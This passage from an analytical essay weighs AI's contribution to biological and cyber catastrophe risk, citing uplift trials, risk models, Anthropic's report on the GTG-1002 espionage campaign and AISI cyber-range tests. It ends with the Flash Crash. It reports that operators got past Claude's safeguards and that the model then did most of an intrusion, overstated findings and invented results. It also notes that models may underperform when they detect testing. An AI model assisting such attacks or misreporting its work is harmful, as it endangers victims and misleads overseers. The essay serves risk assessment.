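With seven steps, strong actors account for about 95% of the expected successes, even though weak actors outnumber them 10,000 to one. With three steps, weak actors account for about three quarters. Removing a step makes a weak actor ten times as likely to succeed but a strong actor only 1.1 times as likely, so as the chain gets shorter, the share of the risk that comes from weak actors rises quickly. Sandberg and Nelson's general model behaves the same way. They would expect a powerful perpetrator if an attack happened today, but that expectation could reverse quickly as technology removes steps.

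In my table, I assumed that every actor is equally willing to attempt a biological attack, which is unrealistic. States, for example, have easier ways to wage war. Each group's actual share of the risk depends on how many of its members attempt an attack.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that making several steps easier has much the same effect as removing whole steps, which AI may not do. They judge that ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could ease four of the seven steps in their chain. They cite an opposing view from Peppin and colleagues, who consider today's biological AI tools unlikely to add to real-world risk. On Qureshi's account, Peppin's group holds that a tool would have to affect the chain on its own to make a meaningful difference. The product formula supports Qureshi's argument on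 this point, since gains at separate steps multiply. But her group describes its ratings of the four steps as subjective judgments of plausibility, and making a step slightly easier falls far short of removing it.

### One step that may be much harder than the rest

The table also assumes that all steps are equally difficult. When they are not, the hardest step is the main limit on what actors can do, according to the abstract of *Who Should We Fear More*. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Michael Montague, a scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues that one step is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than those before it, and that only well-resourced organisations could get past it.

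Montague argues that an engineered agent capable of a global catastrophe would have to spread by itself and be unfamiliar to the people defending against it. Its spread would depend mostly on its surroundings, including human bodies and behaviour, which are far more complex than the agent, so nobody could calculate it from the design. The developers would have to test the agent, and test it again after each revision, because any change to the design could alter the result. Montague expects neither biotechnology nor AI to help much, because the developers would lack real-world data, not intelligence or computing power.

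If Montague is right, the danger from lone attackers largely disappears. Suppose weak actors had a one in ten million chance of completing a single step and strong actors had a one in two chance. Even if every other step were certain to succeed, the 100,000 weak actors in the example could expect only 0.01 successes in total, while the ten strong actors could expect 5. Montague concludes that wealthy ideological groups such as Aum remain the most relevant threat. He wants governments to put less effort into controlling access to biological tools and more into detecting the large programme that testing requires.

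Montague presents his conclusion as a correction of Sandberg and Nelson, who he says think weak actors pose most of the danger. Their abstract gives that result only for short chains, so the two papers disagree less than he suggests. Montague adds the claim that the decisive step exists and will remain hard. He argues for this from general properties of organisms and engineering, without measurements, and the enormous multiples he gives are his own estimate. His argument also leaves out attacks with known diseases. He expects existing vaccines and medical knowledge to limit the harm from those, but he does not claim they would be harmless. Such an attack could kill a great many people even if it fell well short of a global catastrophe.

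### Better answers on a computer

Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. In their view, lack of information is the main barrier only at ideation. Enhancement and formulation depend heavily on tacit knowledge, while acquisition and delivery involve physical obstacles. Evasion means getting past institutions, such as companies that screen DNA orders. A language model might therefore help a lot with the early, written part of the work and much less with the rest.

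Early tests mainly covered written planning. A RAND exercise published in 2024 found no statistically significant difference in viability between attack plans from teams with a language model and those from teams with only the internet. Models have improved greatly since then. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) notes that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

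*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI helps novices answer questions, rather than how well AI answers them alone. It compared novices who could use several AI models with novices who had only the internet. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, they also did better than experts working without AI, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

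The AI models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them did, so the novices were getting less help than the models could provide. Nearly 90% of the novices reported little difficulty in getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards.

### Small gains in the laboratory

The largest trial so far tested whether those gains carry over to practical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between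 June and August 2025.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no protocol, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

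Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. On cell culture alone, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates on that task were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference.

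So few people finished that the main result is not very informative. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to all five tasks after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a small handicap to a substantial advantage. The AI group also got further through the procedures, and at 21 of the 22 points that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with AI had made it that far.

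In the same statistical model, the improvement for the whole core sequence is only 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Applying the 1.4 at each of three stages in the risk chain would overstate the gain, giving 1.42³, or nearly 2.9. In the invented example, a gain of 1.4 at production alone would raise P from 0.0015 to 0.0021.

Several things kept the gain small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often made mistakes in the cloning task that beginners could not always recognise. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because manual technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, so they did not try one of the more obvious substitutes for an experienced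 colleague.

Together with the results of Zhang and colleagues, this supports the view that practical skill is a barrier distinct from information. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 does not measure tacit knowledge. However, more than half of the novices without AI managed the cell culture task within eight weeks, although it depends on judging cells by eye. Hong and colleagues had expected many fewer to succeed, and this result counts against the stronger versions of that view.

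The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. Participants also did not have to hide their work. On the other hand, they had only eight weeks, could not study at home and used models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. They describe earlier laboratory studies as rare and mostly either short or limited to about ten people. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

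In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes that he would like to see such trials every six months. He thinks finding people who can run them is a bigger obstacle than money. He also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, which are harder to design. The chain of probabilities is one reason to study experts. If AI doubled the chances of a novice with P = 0.0015 and an expert with P = 0.1, the expert's gain would be about 67 times as large in absolute terms.

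### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) to predict them for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the survey's forecast was that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it.

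Both figures were too high, and the one for the AI group was about five times the actual result. The forecasters also expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no measurable difference in the trial. The forecast implies a ratio of 2.25, which is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so that part of the forecast could still be right. The trial organisers' own planning assumptions, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, were even further from the results. These errors matter for nearly every published estimate of biological risk, because those estimates depend on expert judgment where data are missing.

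### From laboratory skill to expected deaths

Righetti's earlier report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), is one of the few attempts to complete the calculation. The report considers a person or very small group that engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Its model has six parameters: how many people have a given level of training, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die if it did.

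He then imagines an AI system that, in a controlled trial, has enabled an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. The system has also helped people write attack plans that an expert panel finds satisfactory. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. In the table, the ranges in brackets cover 90% of the probability.

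| | Without such a system | With it and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

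The increase comes mainly from people with modest training, much as Sandberg and Nelson's model would suggest. In the baseline, Righetti assumes that about 20% of people with doctorates in laboratory biology could make such a virus, compared with 1% of science and engineering graduates, who are over a hundred times as numerous. In the AI scenario, he raises these shares to 40% and 11%. He also doubles the rate at which graduates would try, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million each year.

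Multiplying Righetti's central values, leaving out the chance of arrest, puts the biologists' share of capable attempts at about half at the baseline and about a tenth with AI help. These shares are only rough, because his own results come from simulations that draw each input from a range.

Hong's trial is directly relevant to the first test. It showed nothing close to a gain of ten percentage points, but it does not quite rule one out, because the top of the interval for the main result would raise 6.6% to about 17%. The participants were also mostly undergraduates working on a simplified task, so Righetti's AI scenario remains hypothetical, at least for models from mid-2025.

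### What developers reported in 2026

AI companies also run their own tests, and the ones involving experts resemble a complete attack more closely than the published trials do. Anterola and colleagues collected the companies' findings up to April 2026. In Anthropic's trials, people using its Claude Opus 4 model scored 1.82 times as high on their written protocols as people without it. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just under the warning level of 2 that the company had set in advance. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to be slightly less helpful than its predecessor and more prone to critical errors.

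The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the rise and fall in this series may both be noise. Some recent models can also detect that they are being tested, and may perform worse as a result. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that no plan produced with Claude Mythos Preview was both likely to succeed and much better because of the model. That same month, OpenAI described the biological uplift from GPT-5.5 as modest but kept the model under its "High" safeguards. It had done the same with GPT-5, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice make a known threat.

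These reports are limited as evidence because the companies are assessing products they want to sell, and outsiders cannot repeat the trials. Still, their results show the same general pattern as the independent studies. Anterola and colleagues describe this pattern as large gains in information, growing gains in design, and low and uncertain gains over the whole chain.

### The sceptics' case

*The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, an essay critical of pandemic warnings, quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, Sandberg's co-author. They consider this field of research "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model" and think it neglects states and organised terrorist groups. They object to the balance of attention but welcome the companies' work on pandemics, so the passage supports the charge of overreaction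 less than the essay's title implies.

Righetti partly accepts this point, calling his scenario one narrow route among several and saying that anthrax attacks and state programmes need separate analysis. There is also an arithmetical reason to focus on individuals, since AI could multiply their chances more than any other group's. But that reason holds only if AI lowers the hardest barrier. If Montague is right that it cannot, or if laboratory gains stay as small as in Hong's trial, experts and organised groups deserve more of the effort than they now receive.

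The second complaint, about the lack of data, is harder to answer. N is close to zero for sophisticated attacks in modern times, nobody has observed an attacker complete the whole chain, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge all this about their own formula. Analysts of cyberattacks can correct a bad estimate using recorded breaches, but there are no outcomes to check against in biology. The agreement between Righetti and his reviewers is only mildly reassuring, because the reviewers could see his report and because forecasters did badly on the much simpler question of how many novices would finish three tasks.

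Defenders of the calculations reply that governments and companies must decide on safeguards anyway, and that a model with visible assumptions is easier to criticise than an unexplained impression. Righetti has published his model as an online calculator so that readers can substitute their own figures. The lack of past attacks is also poor evidence about the future if the barriers that prevented them are falling. Anterola and colleagues point to automated laboratory equipment and AI systems that guide laboratory work, which could turn some physical obstacles into informational ones. They add that none of the systems they cite has demonstrated a complete weapon.

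I think the sceptics are right about the absolute numbers. A government cannot decide how much to spend from a range of 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year. The formula is more useful for identifying the most important missing fact, which is fairly clearly how much AI helps at the stages where attackers now fail.

### Why there is no numerical limit yet

Anterola and colleagues looked for a single level of measured risk at which stronger safeguards would become compulsory for all AI companies. They proposed a level for cyberattacks but concluded that the evidence does not yet support one for biology, and they assign no values to N or H.

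No existing test is suitable for measuring how much AI helps with a biological attack. Such a test would have to cover the whole chain of steps, be hard enough that leading models do not already score near the top, and have support from researchers outside the company that uses it. Long-form questions about planning are now too easy for the models. The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory questions, is still hard enough but covers only part of the chain. Anthropic's expert trials cover most of the chain, but other researchers cannot replicate them.

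Instead, they specify how a future limit would work. Experts would estimate how much a model raises the probability of success at each stage and how uncertain they are, and a computer simulation would combine the estimates thousands of times. The limit would apply if P rose by more than a fixed multiple, such as two, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. The improvement would also have to be concentrated at acquisition, formulation and delivery, so that more good advice about planning alone could not trigger the limit.

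Nobody has yet produced estimates for those three stages. Until someone does, companies must choose their safeguards without an agreed number. In his lessons from the trial, Righetti advises companies to develop safeguards before a study shows an urgent need, partly because they will need experience operating them.

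## The 2025 espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent

The evidence on AI-enabled cyberattacks includes real cases, whereas the evidence on biological attacks consists of trials and forecasts. In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Most of what is publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

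Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. In the ten days after noticing the activity, the company banned the accounts it found, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

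### What the AI did and what people decided

The operators chose the targets, built a software framework that directed several copies of Claude at once, and got around Claude's safeguards for long enough to launch the campaign. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

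| Task | Claude's time | Operators' time | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in |
| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | Reviewed the results and approved what to take |

Anthropic says in a shorter summary that people made important decisions at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion. They decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take and keep.

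Anthropic estimates, from the pace and volume of requests, that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It describes the human operators' 10% to 20% as a share of total effort, which is a different quantity. In the two examples above, the operators account for about 1% to 14% of the time. But time is a poor measure of their contribution, since the attack depended on the targets they chose and the framework they wrote.

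Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### A capability the group could rent

If Anthropic's attribution is right, the intent predated AI, since intelligence services have always wanted other countries' secrets. The capability came mostly from a commercial AI service and open-source tools for testing network security, all of which anyone could obtain. The group's own development work went into connecting them. Execution was then largely automatic, apart from the approvals.

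Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, had to build its capability over years, with recruits, factories and equipment, and its biological programme still failed. The difference is partly due to the kind of attack. Every step of a network intrusion takes place on computers, so an AI agent can carry it out as well as advise on it. A failed intrusion attempt can usually be detected within seconds and is easy to repeat, whereas a failed cell culture can take days to detect and an agent needs a person to redo it.

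Aum and GTG-1002 also started from different positions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing threat actors by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Aum had money and time but was weak in relevant knowledge and organisation. Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so AI probably helped it more by saving skilled labour than by supplying missing knowledge. The case shows that an AI agent can do most of the work of an intrusion, but it can't be used to measure uplift because nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the same people would have breached without Claude.

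A company that rents out access to a closed model can cut an attacker off, but nobody can cut off someone running an *open-weight* model, whose files anyone can download and use privately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the unusually large gains that closed models made in April 2026.

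### Doubts about the evidence

Some outside security researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's account. One complaint was that it named no victims and contained no *indicators of compromise*, the network addresses, file fingerprints and similar traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Outsiders therefore could not check who was responsible or how much the AI had done. Others pointed out that the attackers used ordinary tools, which suggested that AI had sped up familiar methods without adding new ones. Some doubted that attackers could get such dependable work from a model that legitimate users found unreliable.

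The first complaint is the most serious. Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, but that does not help independent readers. The day after publication, it also corrected its summary, which had given the peak speed as thousands of requests per second, to say that there were thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The correction lowers the stated rate by a factor of a hundred or more but does not change the main account.

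Anthropic stresses that the tools were ordinary and considers this a reason for concern, because an attack that needs no special software is easier for other groups to copy. The doubt about reliability is a weaker objection to Anthropic's report, which described frequent errors and only a few confirmed breaches.

### Similar attacks in 2026

Later cases make it less likely that GTG-1002 was isolated or badly misread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and concludes that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted GTG-1002's way of working.

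One group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it escaped detection. In another case, Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. One of their automated searches produced more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in network equipment in a single month. A suspected affiliate of the criminal collective ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for the accounts of more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of that work.

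The smallest attacker was one French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform. The month-long operation used stolen access keys, so other customers paid for the AI.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. It also sees only the use of its own models. Still, it published indicators of compromise for several of the cases, and Microsoft had separately described one of the Russian-linked group's methods in July 2026. In a wider set of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that skill at orchestrating AI now separates high-risk from low-risk users, as technical skill once did.

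Other evidence comes from outside the AI companies. In November 2026, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation warned about ARTEX, a free tool that directs AI agents to test or attack computer networks. According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, the FBI said that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill attack several targets at once, and that some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. The developer had withdrawn the tool in October, but copies kept circulating. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that the security firm Check Point found 1,608 publicly reachable installations. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers rather than attackers.

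ARTEX has no AI model of its own and can use any of several from outside companies, so an attacker banned by one company can switch to another's model. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on machines that attackers controlled, partly because they were cheap and showed no obvious safeguards against requests presented as security testing.

### What models can do in tests

Criminal cases show what attackers have tried, but seldom how often they failed. AISI measures failure rates directly by letting models attack simulated networks. Its best-known test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must take it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how a model first did so in April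 2026, after which harder tests followed.

| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower, an industrial site | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
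| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy, a better-secured company | 0 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

To finish a 32-step chain in 30% of attempts, a model must succeed at each step about 96% of the time on average, since 0.96³² is roughly 0.3. A 60% success rate requires a little over 98% per step. Small gains in reliability can therefore turn a model that usually stalls into one that usually finishes. With only ten attempts each time, the change from three successes to six could still be chance. The average number of steps completed is more informative. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

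The December results are harder to attribute to luck. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network had stronger security controls and that its designers had planted no route through it, so the models had to find one themselves. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that one further GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated fault. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

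The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no security team was watching or responding. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that an important Windows protection was off and that a configuration mistake let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he said it is also not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

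### Nine models of added harm

To get from test scores to harm, an analyst has to estimate how attackers would use the ability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of attack. Each of their models has four factors:

- the number of attackers;
- the number of attempts each makes in a year;
- the probability that an attempt succeeds;
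- the damage from a success.

This is the formula N × P × H from the biological case, with N split in two and harm expressed as economic damage per year. The probability of success is broken into a chain of steps based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' tactics.

For each kind of attack, Murray and colleagues used threat reports and past cases to estimate the factors for attackers with little or no AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve problems of a given difficulty from two published hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts answered in a Delphi study, which had two rounds with a discussion in between, and gave a range around each estimate. A computer simulation then combined the estimates into a spread of possible totals.

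In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. No single factor explains the increase. The estimates imply that AI increases both the quantity and the quality of attacks, in proportions that vary by type of attack. Because the factors multiply, a 20% gain in each would roughly double expected damage. Among the tactics, AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and doing the final damage. The results did not consistently show whether AI helps skilled or unskilled attackers more.

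The count of seven is uncertain because human experts completed the Delphi study for only one model. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates at scale, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. The simulated experts matched the human ones closely on probabilities but often predicted less uplift in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The human experts also disagreed most about those quantities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their results are best read as organised expert opinion about where AI helps. Such opinion can be far off, as it was when experts overestimated AI's effect in the biology trial.

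### From an intrusion to a catastrophe

The cases above consist of spying, theft and extortion. To turn an intrusion into a catastrophe, an attacker would need to take at least three more steps: reach systems that people's lives depend on, make them fail dangerously, and keep operators from restoring them before the harm spreads. Neither GTG-1002's campaign nor the Zero Energy test provides much evidence about any of these steps.

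Spies choose targets for the information they hold, and they benefit from staying hidden. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 passed its access to other teams for longer-term use. A saboteur would have to give up secrecy and would often want different targets, such as power, water or hospital systems. But a spy's access to a chemical manufacturer's network, for example, might also be useful for sabotage. Anthropic describes only intelligence collection in this case.

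There is little evidence of physical effects. The Cooling Tower test simulates an attack on industrial equipment. In April 2026, Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the test that involves ordinary office computers, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack machinery. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May the newer version had completed the whole attack three times, though the simulated network had no defenders. In a real attack, ShinyHunters affiliates who broke into an energy company claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as a claim. Even if it were true, an attacker would need to control a great many chargers to threaten a power grid, and the grid's operators would respond.

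The nine risk models do not fill this gap. One covers infrastructure disruption, but its result is still an annual financial loss. An attack that shuts down a few hospitals could kill people yet cost far less than a multibillion-dollar attack that kills nobody.

Defenders can use the same AI, and they can often look for flaws before an attacker does. The news site CyberScoop reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks tested its products with recent models and then published advisories covering 26 catalogued flaws, compared with fewer than five in a typical month. When AISI had several models examine systems for weaknesses, every model found something worth fixing. But the flaws also have to be fixed. Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, and to take old systems offline if they cannot update or monitor them. That is difficult for a hospital or a water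 company that depends on such a system every day. Better protection for software companies may therefore do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe if the organisations whose failure would kill people are the slowest to benefit.

It is also hard to tell how much attackers hold back. GTG-1002's operators approved each escalation themselves, which kept the AI from going further than they wanted. They may have done so out of caution, but they also had to check the work of an unreliable assistant, and it is unclear from Anthropic's account which reason mattered more. Human approval also offers no protection against intrusions that nobody ordered, of the kind AI agents carried out in July 2026.

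States also hold back because an attack that kills people invites retaliation and uses up access that may have taken months to gain. Criminals usually want their victims to stay in business and pay. But as AI makes intrusions easier, more individuals and small groups will be able to carry them out, and some may have none of these reasons for restraint. A government might keep its access to a foreign power grid for years without using it, but a sect that wanted to hasten the apocalypse, as Aum did, would have little reason to wait. Judging from their choice of targets, none of the attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cyber cases appears to have had such an aim.

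## The 2010 Flash Crash and experiments with groups of AI agents

The cases so far all involve an attacker, but according to the leading account, the 2010 Flash Crash happened mainly because ordinary trading programs reacted to one another. On the afternoon of 6 May, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The crash was nowhere near a catastrophe, but exchanges record every trade, so researchers can follow it second by second, which is rarely possible for other collective failures.

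Five months later, the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report. MarketWatch published an edited summary of it in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of completed trades to classify more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. The report and the study agree closely, but they are not independent, because the regulators based part of their report on an early version of the study.

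### From the sell order to the halt

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders were already nervous about European government debt. The value of standing offers to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m., which left less demand to absorb a large sale.

| Eastern time | What happened |
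|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in shares it owns |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within very short periods, take some of the contracts and build up a net holding of about 3,300 |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | They sell about 2,000 of these, and the E-mini falls by about 3% |
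| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Standing offers to buy are below 1% of their morning level. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically halts E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, prices steady and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
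| About 2:51 | The mutual fund's program finishes selling, while prices are rising |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund's order of 75,000 contracts was large but not extraordinary, at about 3% of the average daily volume of about 2.4 million in the three days before the crash. The speed of the sale was more unusual. In a similar earlier sale, the fund had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using human traders and programs that factored in price and time. On 6 May it used a program that responded only to trading volume, and the sale took about 20 minutes.

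The second half of the crash took place in individual shares, after the E-mini had started to recover. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had stopped doing so. Some orders to sell at any price therefore met only *stub quotes*, token offers that dealers post far from the market price because the rules require them to quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from nearly $40 to one cent and back within about four minutes. Shares in some other companies briefly traded at $100,000. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier.

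### Sensible rules with a bad combined effect

Most of the programs seem to have done roughly what their owners wanted.

| Participant | What it did | Why this made sense | Effect when others reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund | Aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume | In a busy market, a large order usually moves the price less | It sold faster as volume rose |
| High-frequency traders | Bought contracts and soon sold them again | Small holdings limit a trader's losses | Volume rose without any lasting buyers |
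| Arbitrageurs, who trade on price gaps between markets | Bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares | The price gap offered a profit | The fall spread to the stock market |
| Dealers in shares | Paused automatically after sharp price moves | Staff could check for faulty data or bad news | Many buyers disappeared at once |

The mutual fund's program and the high-frequency traders formed a feedback loop. The program used trading volume to gauge how much more selling the market could absorb, but the traders were creating much of that volume by passing the same contracts to one another.

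A simplified model shows how strong such a loop can become. Suppose other business produces a volume of B contracts a minute, and each contract that the fund sells changes hands m times before someone keeps it. If the fund sold s contracts in the last minute, it sells the following number in the next:

0.09 × (B + m × s)

As long as 0.09 × m is below 1, sales settle at 0.09 × B ÷ (1 − 0.09 × m). If B is 20,000, an illustrative figure, they settle at just under 2,000 contracts a minute when m is 1, about 3,300 when m is 5 and 18,000 when m is 10. If m is above about 11, the program sells faster every minute until it has nothing left. A modest change in how other traders behave can therefore make a harmless rule dangerous. Nobody knows the true value of m on 6 May, and it would have changed from second to second.

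Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the fast traders had behaved unusually during the crash. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts, which had made about a third of all E-mini trades by volume over the previous three days. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on those days or the day of the crash, so they could not have absorbed an order of 75,000. The statistical relationship between their holdings and prices did not change significantly as the market fell, so the traders were following their usual pattern, but it did more damage in those conditions.

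This finding is limited because Kirilenko and colleagues had no data on orders that never led to a trade. They also do not claim to have measured cause and effect, since holdings and prices influence each other. They found that slower dealers did change their behaviour as prices fell, as economic theory predicts for dealers near the limit of the risk they can bear.

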